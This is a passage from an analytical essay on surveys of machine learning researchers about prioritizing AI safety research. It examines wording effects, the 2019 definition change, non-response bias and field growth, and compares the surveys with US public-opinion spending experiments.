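In 2023 AI Impacts tested the priority question alongside a new version that differed by one item in the list of examples. This is the only split-sample experiment on the priority question in the three surveys, and it tests a much smaller change than the wording changes that have changed answers in other surveys.

### A fifth example of safety research

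About half of the 1,329 people who answered the priority question in 2023 saw the same four examples as respondents in 2016 and 2022. The others also saw a fifth, on developing ways to identify, measure and reduce bias in AI models. Such research might check whether a program that screens job applications rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The extra example might have raised support among researchers who care about fairness, or lowered it among those who consider fairness separate from safety.

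Grace and colleagues compared the two groups with a Welch t-test and found no significant difference (t(1327) = −0.58, p = 0.564, d = −0.03), so they combined the answers.

A Welch t-test compares the averages of two groups without assuming that answers are equally spread out in both. It requires numerical answers, such as scores from −2 to +2. The statistic *t* is the gap between the two averages divided by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. With groups this large, a *t* above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. The *p* value means that if the fifth example had no effect, a gap at least this big would still appear in 56% of repetitions. The 1327 in brackets reflects the number of answers.

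The last figure, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. AI Impacts gives the 2023 answers as 2% "much less", 6% "less", 22% "about the same", 36% "more" and 34% "much more". Their standard deviation is 0.99, so one unit of *d* is almost exactly one step on the five-point scale. The two groups were therefore about 0.03 steps apart, equivalent to 3 in every 100 people moving one step in the same direction. The minus sign only reflects the order in which the analysts subtracted the averages.

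A non-significant result doesn't prove that the example had no effect, but it does limit how large the effect could be. For two groups of equal size, the standard error of a small *d* is about 2/√*n*, which here is 2/√1329, or 0.055. The 95% interval is then

−0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.055, or about −0.14 to +0.08

The average answer rose by about half a step between 2016 and 2023, so even an effect at the far end of this interval would be less than a third of the rise. An effect of 0.14 would change the support share by roughly 5 points. Because only half of the respondents saw the new example, it could have shifted the combined 2023 figure by at most 2 or 3 points, which is too little to have hidden a large increase after 2022.

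### A weak test

The result mostly shows that adding a fifth example to an already very broad list has little effect on researchers' answers. The new example, research on reducing bias in AI systems, already fitted the definition because such bias is a risk. On AI Impacts' results page, it is fourth of five, between formal verification and policy research, where a hurried reader could easily miss it. About half of the respondents had also rated a scenario about biased AI earlier in the survey, so the idea wasn't new to them.

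Other changes would have been more informative:

- **Removing the example about existential risk.** If support went up, the example had been putting people off. If it went down, worry about extinction was behind some of the support.
- **Giving no examples.** This would show whether people rely on the list or answer from the phrase "AI safety research" alone.
- **Naming only one kind of research.** Separate groups could answer about interpretability, formal verification, existential risk or policy, which would show which of them researchers want more of.
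- **Stating a cost.** The question could ask whether society should prioritize safety research more even if that left less money for other AI research.

The 2023 sample was large enough for at least one experiment on the question's wording. With about 665 people per version, a true difference of 7 percentage points in the share who supported prioritizing AI safety research would have been statistically significant about four times out of five.

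### Larger effects in the same surveys

Researchers' answers to other ESPAI questions depend heavily on the wording. The gap between 17 and 34 years in the HLMI forecasts is the clearest case. Asking for probabilities rather than dates also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is not limited to one sample. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger, at about 70 years in 2023 (2047 versus 2116). But Grace and colleagues note that the wording was not the only difference. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a very hard case may have led them to give a later final date.

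Changes in wording sometimes matter much less. Grace and colleagues asked in three ways how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for extinction caused by "future AI advances", 5% for the same outcome within 100 years, and 10% for extinction caused by human inability to control AI systems. The last answer is odd because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Still, the mean answers to these two questions were fairly close, at 19% for loss of control and 16% for AI advances in general.

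All of these are forecasts, though, and a person with no firm estimate may lean on any hint in the question. Whether someone wants more safety research is a different kind of judgment, so a long series of experiments on American public opinion is a better comparison.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Since 1973 the General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago, has asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1984 the organizers began asking random groups of respondents about the same areas of spending under different names.

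In the most famous result, 64% of respondents in 1984 said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while 25% said so about "welfare" (Tom Smith, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, 1987). In 1985 the figures were 65% and 19%, so anyone who had seen only one version of the question would have badly misjudged how Americans felt about helping the poor.

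Smith considered the theory that "welfare" is a code word for race, but racial attitudes were about equally related to support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor." He thought it more likely that "welfare" made people think of waste and bureaucracy. The word also seemed to make them think of taxes. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely to say their own taxes were too high, while those who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to say so. The link with welfare did not appear in 1985, though Smith treats that year as an outlier.

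The organizers repeated the experiment for decades. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith 2006) compares eleven pairs of wordings over 15 surveys and about 29,300 respondents. The table shows seven of the pairs. Each gap is the percentage who answered "too little" under the first wording minus the percentage who did under the second.

| First wording | Second wording | Average gap | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
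| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 | −46.8 (1987) | −38.3 (1984) |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 | +18.3 (1987) | +32.2 (1994) |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 | +4.6 (2004) | +16.7 (1987) |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 | +3.1 (2000) | +12.1 (1993) |
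| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 | −0.6 (1990) | +16.5 (1984) |
| The space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 | −1.7 (1988) | +1.9 (1984 and others) |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 | −4.4 (1987) | +1.5 (2004) |

The effects of wording changes range from very large to none. Dropping "program" from "space exploration program" gives people no new reason to like or dislike it, and the extra example in the 2023 ESPAI was probably closer to that change than to replacing "welfare" with "the poor". Even a loaded word like "welfare" doesn't always change the answers. The polling firm YouGov asked half of its respondents who receives "government welfare" and how well it works, and asked the other half the same questions about "government assistance". The answers did not differ significantly. However, those questions weren't about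 how much to spend, and neither version replaced "welfare" with "the poor".

The 2023 result doesn't show that answers to the priority question are robust to wording in general. Researchers might answer very differently if asked about "research on long-term existential risks from AI" rather than "making AI systems reliable", and nobody has tried either wording on ESPAI respondents.

### Why "more" is an easy answer

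Some of the larger gaps in the table arise because a promised result ("solving the problems of the big cities") appeals to people more than an expense ("assistance to big cities"). Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, explain the difference between "halting crime" and "law enforcement" in the same way. The priority question also describes AI safety research by its goal. Few people oppose minimizing the risks of AI, and skeptics have to think of objections on their own, such as that the research might not work or that the money could do more good elsewhere.

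When a question doesn't mention cost, most causes attract support. In 2018, Smith and Son found more people wanting to increase spending than to cut it in 19 of 23 areas, even though 53% said their own federal income tax was too high and under 3% said it was too low. People can consistently want better schools and lower taxes, but a government has to find the money for both. In an experiment reported in *Public Attitudes Toward Social Spending in the United States* (Faricy and Ellis, 2013), people supported the same social programs more when the programs took the form of tax breaks rather than direct spending, possibly because a tax break looks less like an expense, although it also costs the government money.

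Machine learning researchers may find it even easier to answer "more". More safety research could mean more grants and jobs in their own field, while the cost might fall on people in other fields. They were much less enthusiastic when asked to compare Russell's problem with other problems in AI. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 31% called work on it more or much more valuable, and 30% called it less or much less valuable. Part of this difference in enthusiasm is probably due to the question's narrower subject.

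The tendency to answer "more" has limits. In 2016, half of the respondents did not give that answer, even though the question used the same definition and mentioned cost no more than in later years.

### Level and trend

Like non-response bias, a wording effect distorts the trend only if its size changes. The measured change is

change in opinion + (wording effect in the later year − wording effect in the earlier year)

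If the appealing definition and the lack of a stated tradeoff added 20 points to support in each survey, a more neutral question would have found 29% support in 2016 and 50% in 2023. Support would still have risen by 21 points, but the claim that a large majority of researchers wants more safety research would be wrong.

The American experiments show that wording effects often cancel out in comparisons over time. Smith and Son calculate a net score by subtracting the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little". Between 2014 and 2018, the score for "improving the condition of blacks" rose from +17 to +50, and the score for "assistance to blacks" rose from +4 to +36. The gap between the two wordings was about 14 points in both years, but both scores rose by about 32 points. In eight of the eleven pairs of wordings that Smith followed, the gap did not change significantly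 over time.

The exceptions were crime, drugs and big cities. According to Smith and Son, the share saying the country spent too little on "dealing with drug addiction" fell from 73% to 60% between 1989 and 1991, while the share for "drug rehabilitation" fell only from about 63% to 61%. The measured trend therefore depended on the wording, even though neither wording changed during that period. For crime, Smith suggests that "halting the rising crime rate" lost some of its advantage in the 1990s because crime was falling and more people noticed that the phrase was out of date, though he had no easy way to test this.

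Something similar happened in the ESPAI's forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of occupations moved more than 25 years later. Only 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022 answered the question about occupations, however. Keeping the wording the same is therefore a good safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee that the wording has the same effect each time.

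Wording could explain the whole rise in the priority question between 2016 and 2022, with no change in opinion or in who answered, only if the same text had become about 20 points more favorable to safety research in six years. In Smith's eleven pairs of wordings, the largest change in the gap between any two years is 17 points, for drugs, and some of that is sampling error. That figure isn't a strict upper limit, because comparing two wordings can't detect a shift that affects both equally, as a change in the meaning of "AI safety" might. Still, the comparison makes wording a much better explanation for part of the rise than for all of it.

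## The 2019 survey, with a different definition and returning respondents

In the autumn of 2019, Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and colleagues found that 68% of those who answered wanted AI safety research prioritized more. Theirs was the only one of the four surveys conducted between 2016 and 2022, and it changed almost every phrase of the priority question. Estimating how much of the rise had happened by then therefore requires knowing how the new wording affected the answers.

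Most of the 524 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and the rest had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI. Zhang and colleagues offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card by lottery. AI safety was one of many topics in the survey, which also covered trust in governments and companies, military uses of AI, publishing norms, migration and forecasts. The median respondent spent about 17 minutes on it. Zhang and colleagues report in their companion paper on forecasts that a technical error removed some questions for part of the sample, so they sent out a corrected version in March 2020.

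### The answers

The results for AI safety come from 284 of the 524 respondents.

| Answer | People | Share of all 284 | Share of the 276 who gave an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much less | 4 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Less | 11 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| About the same | 68 | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| More | 109 | 38.4% | 39.5% |
| Much more | 84 | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| I don't know | 8 | 2.8% | – |

The last column is better for comparison with the ESPAI, because the ESPAI's five answers don't include "I don't know". Its support share is 70% (95% interval about 65% to 75%). On the scale from −2 to +2, the average answer was 0.93, about twice the 2016 average and almost the same as in 2022.

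The journal version of the governance paper, from August 2021, compares the 68% with 49% for 2016 instead of the older 47%. AI Impacts didn't restate its 2016 figures until 2022, so someone had evidently reanalyzed the 2016 answers by August 2021.

### Familiarity and differences between groups

Just before the priority question, respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety research on a slider from 0 (for example, never having heard of the concept) to 4 (for example, having worked on it). Only 3% chose 0, while 25% chose 1, 32% chose 2, 25% chose 3 and 15% chose 4. They had already read the team's definition, so a specialist in fooling image classifiers could choose 4 even if they had never called their work "AI safety".

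This result can't be explained just by people wanting more research on the subject they work on. Even if all 42 respondents with the highest familiarity rating wanted more safety research, at least 151 of the other 242, or 62%, did too. Familiarity was only weakly linked to support. Each step up the familiarity slider went with an answer 0.1 steps higher on the priority scale, and familiarity explained about 1.5% of the variation in answers. The estimated link was just over twice its standard error, and fell below that with controls for gender, region and workplace.

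The clearest difference was by gender. Men's answers averaged about half a step lower than those of women and people of other genders, a gap as large as the one between the 2016 and 2019 averages. But about nine in ten respondents were men, so a small change in that proportion would hardly affect the overall average. The team found no differences by region or between industry and academia that were statistically significant after correcting for testing many groups at once. Familiarity varied somewhat more by country, averaging 2.5 among people with undergraduate degrees from the United States and 2.0 among those with degrees from China.

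Other answers suggest that respondents were thinking about ordinary reliability at least as much as alignment. The team asked them to rate from 0 to 3 how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years. The safety of autonomous vehicles averaged 2.58, and preventing critical failures, such as a power outage lasting several days, averaged 2.57. Making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values averaged 2.35.

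Respondents who wanted safety research prioritized more were also more likely to say that research institutions should practice pre-publication review, meaning serious discussion of a paper's ethical implications before it comes out. The question told respondents to consider drawbacks such as the time it would take researchers, and 59% still agreed. This is slight evidence that people didn't answer "more" only because it would cause them no inconvenience.

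### How the wording changed

Zhang and colleagues described AI safety research as work to make AI systems robust, trustworthy and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". They asked how much it should be prioritized "relative to today", and gave the tech industry, academia and governments as examples of who might prioritize it. The table compares this question with the 2016 one. Its last column is a judgment, because nobody has tested these changes in an experiment.

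| Part of the question | 2016 | 2019 | Likely effect on support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim of the research | Minimizing risks | Robust, trustworthy systems that do what the operator intends | Up |
| Research that mainly improves capabilities | Excluded | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Interpretability | An example, if done for safety | An example, with no purpose stated | Slightly up |
| Long-term existential risks | An example | Dropped | Up among skeptics, down among the worried |
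| Formal verification | An example | Dropped | Little |
| Policy research | An example | Dropped | Down |
| Coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Not listed | Added | Up |
| Matching the operator's true intentions | Not listed | Added | Unclear |
| Who should prioritize it | Society | Industry, academia and governments, for instance | Unclear |
| "I don't know" | Not offered | Offered | Down by about 2 points |

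The new aim probably made the most difference. Anyone who builds software can want it to be robust and trustworthy, but a researcher had to see AI as at least somewhat risky to want more work on minimizing its risks. The new example about inputs also described a popular research topic. Many machine learning authors in 2019 had read papers about stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign, or medical programs that fail on images from a different hospital.

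Dropping existential risk from the definition could have raised or lowered support. Some researchers thought work on existential risk was a waste of effort, and the 2019 question gave them less to object to. Others may have supported safety research mainly because of that example, though the example about operators' intentions was similar.

The effect of no longer excluding capability research is also hard to predict. Someone who works on making driving systems more accurate could now count their own work as safety research, and might want more of it. But respondents might also think that a category that includes so much existing work needs less of an increase, and answer "about the same".

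Zhang and colleagues call their description of AI safety broad. It is broader than the ESPAI's in its treatment of capability research, but narrower in that it leaves out policy and most misuse. It leaves out most misuse because it focuses on the operator's intentions, so a surveillance system that reliably does what a dictator wants would do well by this standard.

The team revised the definition after consulting machine learning researchers who work on AI safety. The new definition may therefore have been closer to how specialists saw their field in 2019, and possibly also more attractive to their colleagues. Zhang and colleagues repeated in a 2022 summary that the change in definition may explain the difference from 2016.

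The questions that came before the safety questions also differed. In the 2019 survey's published questionnaire, respondents first rated issues such as autonomous vehicles and data privacy, and answered questions about trust in institutions. The ESPAI's respondents had just been thinking about superhuman machines and human extinction.

### The respondents who came back

Eighty-four people took both the 2016 ESPAI and the 2019 survey, so the team could have checked whether individuals had changed their minds about safety research, but neither of its papers makes that comparison. The companion paper compares their answers only on forecasts and the long-run impact of HLMI. The governance paper reports all respondents' safety answers together and recommends panel studies of attitudes as future work.

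The returning respondents may not have seen the old wording on safety. Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, wrote that they had received exactly the same question as in 2016, "including re HLMI and milestones", in a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), a forum post sharing the ESPAI's findings. He didn't mention the priority question, and the published questionnaire contains only the new definition. If returning respondents saw that definition, their answers could have changed because of the wording, even if their views hadn't.

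A comparison would also have involved very few people. In 2016, 167 of 352 respondents answered the priority question, and in 2019, 284 of 524 did. If chance alone determined who got the question each time, about 22 of the 84 returning respondents answered it in both years. Suppose support among those 22 rose from 11 people to 15, in line with the overall figures. Even if four people switched to "more" and nobody switched away from it, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. If the team had asked all 84 the question in 2019, about 40 would have had an earlier answer to compare. Eight switches in one direction and none in the other would have been strong evidence of a change in opinion.

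Even without the 2016 answers, the team could compare returning respondents, about 45 of whom should have answered the priority question in 2019, with the researchers it contacted for the first time that year. If about 70% of both groups wanted more safety research, replacement would explain little of the rise. If only half of the returning respondents did, replacement would be the leading explanation, and the new definition would look less important because the 2016 group's support would have barely changed under it. The team promised respondents privacy and doesn't release individual answers, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

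The published panel results do include a related attitude, which is how good or bad respondents thought HLMI would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents gave probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the team converted these to a score from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). Among the 68 people who answered in both years, the average was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, with a 95% interval for the change of about −0.19 to +0.17. If these people came to want more safety research, it was probably not because they had become much more pessimistic about HLMI.

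Even these 68 may not be typical of the 2016 respondents. Only 14% of returning respondents had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not return.

### How much of the rise came before 2019

Taken at face value, the 2019 result means the causes of the rise predate GPT-3. When the main survey closed, OpenAI had released only the smaller versions of GPT-2. But research on fooling neural networks had grown quickly, and a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

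Alternatively, the new definition may have raised the 2019 figure, and support under the ESPAI's wording may have been lower that year and still growing.

| Points added by the 2019 wording | Support under the ESPAI's wording in 2019 | Part of the 2016–2022 rise already complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | All |
| 5 | 65% | About four fifths |
| 10 | 60% | About half |
| 20 | 50% | Almost none |

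If support had grown steadily from 2016 to 2022, it would have been about 60% in the autumn of 2019. A wording effect of 10 points would therefore be enough to make steady growth look like an early jump. In Smith's experiments on American public opinion, the average gap between "halting the rising crime rate" and "law enforcement" was about that large, and the 2019 team changed much more of its question. An effect of 20 points, enough to explain the whole difference from 2016, is harder to believe but possible.

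The close match between the 2019 and 2022 figures is fairly weak evidence that the new wording made no difference. If the new wording could have put the 2019 figure anywhere between 60% and 80%, it would have landed within two points of the 2022 figure about one time in five. If the wording had no effect and opinion was flat after 2019, the figures would still match this closely only about two times in five because of sampling error. The match therefore favors the early rise by roughly two to one, and a reader who expects such an extensive change in wording to affect answers could reasonably remain unconvinced.

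The wording does seem to have affected the answers. In 2019, only 5% of those with an opinion wanted safety research prioritized less, compared with 13% in 2016 (as restated) and 11% in 2022. Chance would rarely produce either gap. It is more likely that the 2019 question put fewer people off than that opposition halved and then doubled. If so, it probably also moved some people from "about the same" to "more".

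A wording effect of 5 to 10 points seems the most reasonable guess. Support under the ESPAI's wording would then have been 60% to 65% in 2019, give or take another 5 points for sampling error. Between half and four fifths of the rise would already have happened. On this estimate, support was growing well before GPT-3 but had not yet leveled off.

A split-sample experiment on the two definitions would replace the guess with a measurement, at least for the year in which it ran.

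## Who was invited and who answered

Support among respondents could have risen without researchers changing their minds, either because supporters of safety research became more likely to reply or because more supportive newcomers joined the field.

### Invitations and response rates

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited authors had published in | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | Those two and four more |
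| Who got an invitation | All reachable authors | A random half | All reachable authors |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Respondents who finished | – | 73% | 95% |

The 2016 figures come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, which doesn't include the number of respondents who finished the survey. The other figures come from the journal version of the 2023 study by Grace and colleagues. The 15% response rate excludes addresses that bounced. With them included, it would be 14%.

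These response rates are ordinary for such a survey. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Other surveys of similar people have had lower rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that only 6.2% took part in a May 2024 survey, which used a neutral invitation and also went to researchers with 2022 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and other top conferences.

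An ordinary response rate doesn't guarantee an unbiased sample, though. About 85% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't reply. If nothing were known about them, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 96%.

AI Impacts tried to recruit people with no particular interest in the subject. In 2023 it offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a pilot group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The 2016 team had offered a reward too. Payment may itself skew the sample, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher at Google.

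The 2016 invitations did not say what the survey was about, and the 2023 invitations said only that it concerned "the future of AI progress". The first page of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire also mentions only progress in AI. But the 2023 emails named the organizers and linked to earlier, well-publicized rounds of the survey. A curious recipient could therefore find out that the survey covered extinction, whereas in 2016 there was no earlier round to look up.

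### From two venues to six

The rise was over by 2022, so the four venues added in 2023 can't explain it, but they could have affected the comparison between 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues write that the NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, had very similar opinions to the full sample. The only evidence published for this is a comparison of forecasts. The two groups' dates for HLMI were a quarter of a year apart. The largest gap was about six years, for the full automation of labor, which respondents put more than 90 years away. The comparison doesn't include the priority question, so it doesn't show whether the two groups agreed about safety research.

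The overall figure of 70% in 2023 limits how much support could have differed between NeurIPS and ICML authors and the other respondents. For support among the NeurIPS and ICML authors to have been only 49%, 99% of the others would have had to want more safety research. But support could have been 66% among NeurIPS and ICML authors and 76% among the rest, in which case the total would still be 70% and the apparent plateau after 2022 would be a slight fall.

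### Critics of the sample

In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (Scientific American, 2024), several researchers criticized the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does with requests for work from strangers. She suspected that junior people were more likely to answer because they get less email. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

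If people who share Dietterich's objections stay away and people who fear extinction don't, the respondents will be more worried about extinction than the field is. The effect on the priority question is much less clear. Dietterich told the magazine that "we need to fund research to carefully assess each risk and benefit", and van Erven wanted more attention for urgent present-day problems. The survey's definition of AI safety research covers a good deal of both, so either of them could consistently answer "more". A boycott by people with their views might even lower the share of respondents who want safety research prioritized more. Including authors from the ethics conferences would probably raise it. The share would be inflated if theSkeptics who stayed away were people who think AI's risks in general get too much attention.

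### Grace's reply

Katja Grace answered the critics in the *FAQ* that AI Impacts published in October 2025. She accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and that AI safety researchers probably take part more often than others. A handful of people have written to check that their safety-minded colleagues were invited. But she argues that such people are too few to matter. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer for people with a particular interest in the subject. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit because of the questions.

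Nearly all of this is a defense of one result, the median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad. So many respondents gave exactly 5% that removing the most worried people or adding some unworried ones wouldn't change the median. The share of respondents who support more safety research is more sensitive, because every opponent missing from the survey raises it a little.

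Still, her figures can also set limits for the priority question. If all of the 10.3% with a particular interest wanted more safety research, and none of them should have been in the sample, support among the remaining respondents would be 67%. If instead everyone who quit partway and the roughly 4% who skipped a typical question didn't want more, support among those who started would be 64%.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them also opposed more safety research, support among everyone who opened the survey would be 54%, still above the 49% of 2016. Bias from people leaving after they saw the questions therefore can't explain the whole rise. The other 15,000 or so people never opened the survey, and most of them knew little about it beyond what was in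 the email.

Grace's strongest argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else. Such people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern. AI Impacts hasn't published the same comparison for the priority question, though it would be very informative.

The high completion rate is also from 2023, after the rise had ended. In 2022 only 536 of 738 respondents finished, and the priority question comes late in the questionnaire. If none of the 202 who quit had wanted more safety research, support among those who started would have been about 50%, and the rise since 2016 would almost vanish. Most of those who quit had left by the question on the long-run effects of HLMI, which mentions extinction, when 559 people were still answering. They may have left because of that question or because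 they were tired of making forecasts.

The 2023 result makes this explanation unlikely. If quitters had inflated the 2022 figure, support should have fallen back toward 50% in 2023, when almost nobody quit, but it was 70%. For the explanation to hold, actual support would have had to rise by about 20 points in fourteen months.

### How large the bias would have to be

Suppose that 49% of researchers wanted more safety research in 2023, as in 2016, and that supporters were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. The survey would then show a support share of

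0.49*k* / (0.49*k* + 0.51)

This comes to 70% when *k* is about 2.4. The table gives the ratio for other levels of true support and the response rates that would produce the overall rate of 15%.

| True support in 2023 | Supporters who respond | Others who respond | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 21% | 9% | 2.4 |
| 55% | 19% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 18% | 11% | 1.6 |
| 65% | 16% | 13% | 1.3 |
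| 70% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |

A ratio of 2.4 would be very large for an opinion the invitation doesn't mention. In a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter called a threefold effect of concern about risk "implausibly large". The biggest difference Grace and colleagues measured was by workplace: industry researchers' share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents. If industry employs between a fifth and two fifths of the non-respondents, researchers outside it were 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to reply as those in it. But industry researchers have obvious reasons to ignore a survey that pays $50, whatever they think of AI safety. A ratio of 1.3 is easier to believe, and would account for about 5 of the 21 points.

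The bias would also need to have grown since 2016. If supporters had been twice as likely as other researchers to respond in both years, true support would have been about 32% in 2016 and 54% in 2023. Both figures are well below the published ones, but the rise is still roughly 21 points. For bias to explain the whole rise, the ratio of supporters' response rate to other researchers' would need to have become 2.4 times as large as it was in 2016.

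A change in who replied could explain the rise in support more easily in 2023 than in 2022. If supporters had kept replying at the 2016 rate of 21% or 22%, and the overall response rate had fallen only because others dropped out, a constant 49% support would have shown up as 70% in 2023 but only 61% in 2022. To reach 69% in 2022, supporters' response rate would have had to rise to 24% while everyone else's fell by half.

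### Signs that the sample changed

Most of the measured differences between respondents and non-respondents in 2023 had also appeared in 2016. Both teams looked up public information on random samples of people who hadn't replied. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, women took part at around 66% of the base rate, and people who had studied in Asia at 84%. In 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents, a ratio of 54%, and the ratio for people who had studied in Asia was 89%. As Mitchell suspected, junior people were more likely to reply in both years. The 2016 respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for non-respondents, and had fewer citations. In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate.

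Correcting for gender would hardly change the trend. If the half-step gender gap in the 2019 survey also existed in 2016 and 2023, giving women their proper weight would raise the average by about 0.02 steps in each of those years. The average rose by about half a step between them. Region and workplace made no significant difference in 2019.

One question gives some indication of whether people with a special interest in AI risk became more common among respondents, which demographics can't show. The share who said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023. If the survey had begun to attract many more of these people, that share should have grown. This check would miss people whose concern is milder. Another 31% of respondents in 2016 said they had thought about it "a lot", and worried researchers in that group could also have become more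 likely to reply.

The 2022 invitations may have introduced a new source of bias, because some carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about extinction. Markus Anderljung asked at the time whether the logo had caused self-selection, and Stein-Perlman, who helped analyze the data, replied that he didn't think there were data on this. Grace later said she had tried several combinations of logos, including none, and that 8% to 9% of recipients had responded to each before the later reminders. This is only weakly reassuring, because a logo that attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics would bias the answers without changing the response rate. The 2023 survey is better evidence against such a bias, since its emails listed Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts as the affiliations and the share of support was no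 lower.

The most direct test is to follow up with people who didn't reply and ask them the same questions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried this after an earlier survey of AI experts. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, but only three responded. Those three answers didn't support the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though three people are too few to settle much. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra people who respond give different answers. Doing this for the priority question would provide an estimate of *k*.

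### A field that grew fivefold

The field was also growing fast. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors at the two conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271, which was half of its list, so the full list had about 8,500 reachable authors, more than five times as many as in 2016. The number of papers grew at about the same rate, from roughly 670 to 3,500.

At least 81% of the people AI Impacts could have invited in 2022 were not on the 2016 list. Even if every author from 2015 had published at one of the two conferences again in 2021, they would have made up only 19% of the 2022 population. The real share must have been lower, since many of them will have retired, moved into management or had no paper accepted that year.

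Not all of them were new to AI. Someone who published at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 but not in 2015 would count as a newcomer here, even though the 2016 respondents were supposed to represent such people. The proportion who had entered the field since 2016 is probably smaller. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so more than half had started in that area after the first survey, although some will have moved from another part of AI.

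If nobody else changed their mind, support among those already in the field would have stayed at 49%. With newcomers making up a share *n* of the 2022 population, reaching 69% overall requires their support to be

(69 − 49(1 − *n*)) / *n*

| Newcomers' share of the population | Support needed among newcomers |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% |

Unlike non-response, replacement could thus explain the whole rise without implying anything absurd, but only if newcomers were much more supportive than established researchers. Their support would have to be 33 points higher with 60% newcomers, or 25 points higher with 80%. If the gap was 10 points, replacement would account for 6 to 8 points of the rise.

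### Whether newer researchers think differently

Newcomers might well hold different views, since many of them arrived when AI safety was already becoming a recognized branch of machine learning.

This would have to be an effect of when people joined the field, not of being young. If young researchers always favor safety research and become less supportive with age, a population with the same mix of ages should give the same answers in 2016 and 2023. The 2016 respondents had a median career of six years, and the 2023 respondents had a median of five years in their main area. These measures aren't identical, but they don't suggest that the sample became much more junior.

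The published results don't break down the priority question by seniority. As the closest substitute, Grace and colleagues tabulate how many respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Overall, 58% of participants did, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their current field, 51% of those with ten or more and 48% of those with twenty or more. Since about half of respondents had at least five years, the figure for the others must have been around 61%.

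Newer researchers seem somewhat more worried, but the gap of about 7 points is far smaller than the 25 to 33 points that replacement would need to explain the rise. Most of the difference disappears when the same people are grouped by when they began their PhDs, and the figure for those who had started by 2013 is 59%. The table gives no group sizes, so some of these differences may be noise. Worry about catastrophe is also only a rough measure of support for safety research. Replacement probably contributed to the rise, but this evidence gives little reason to think it caused most of it.

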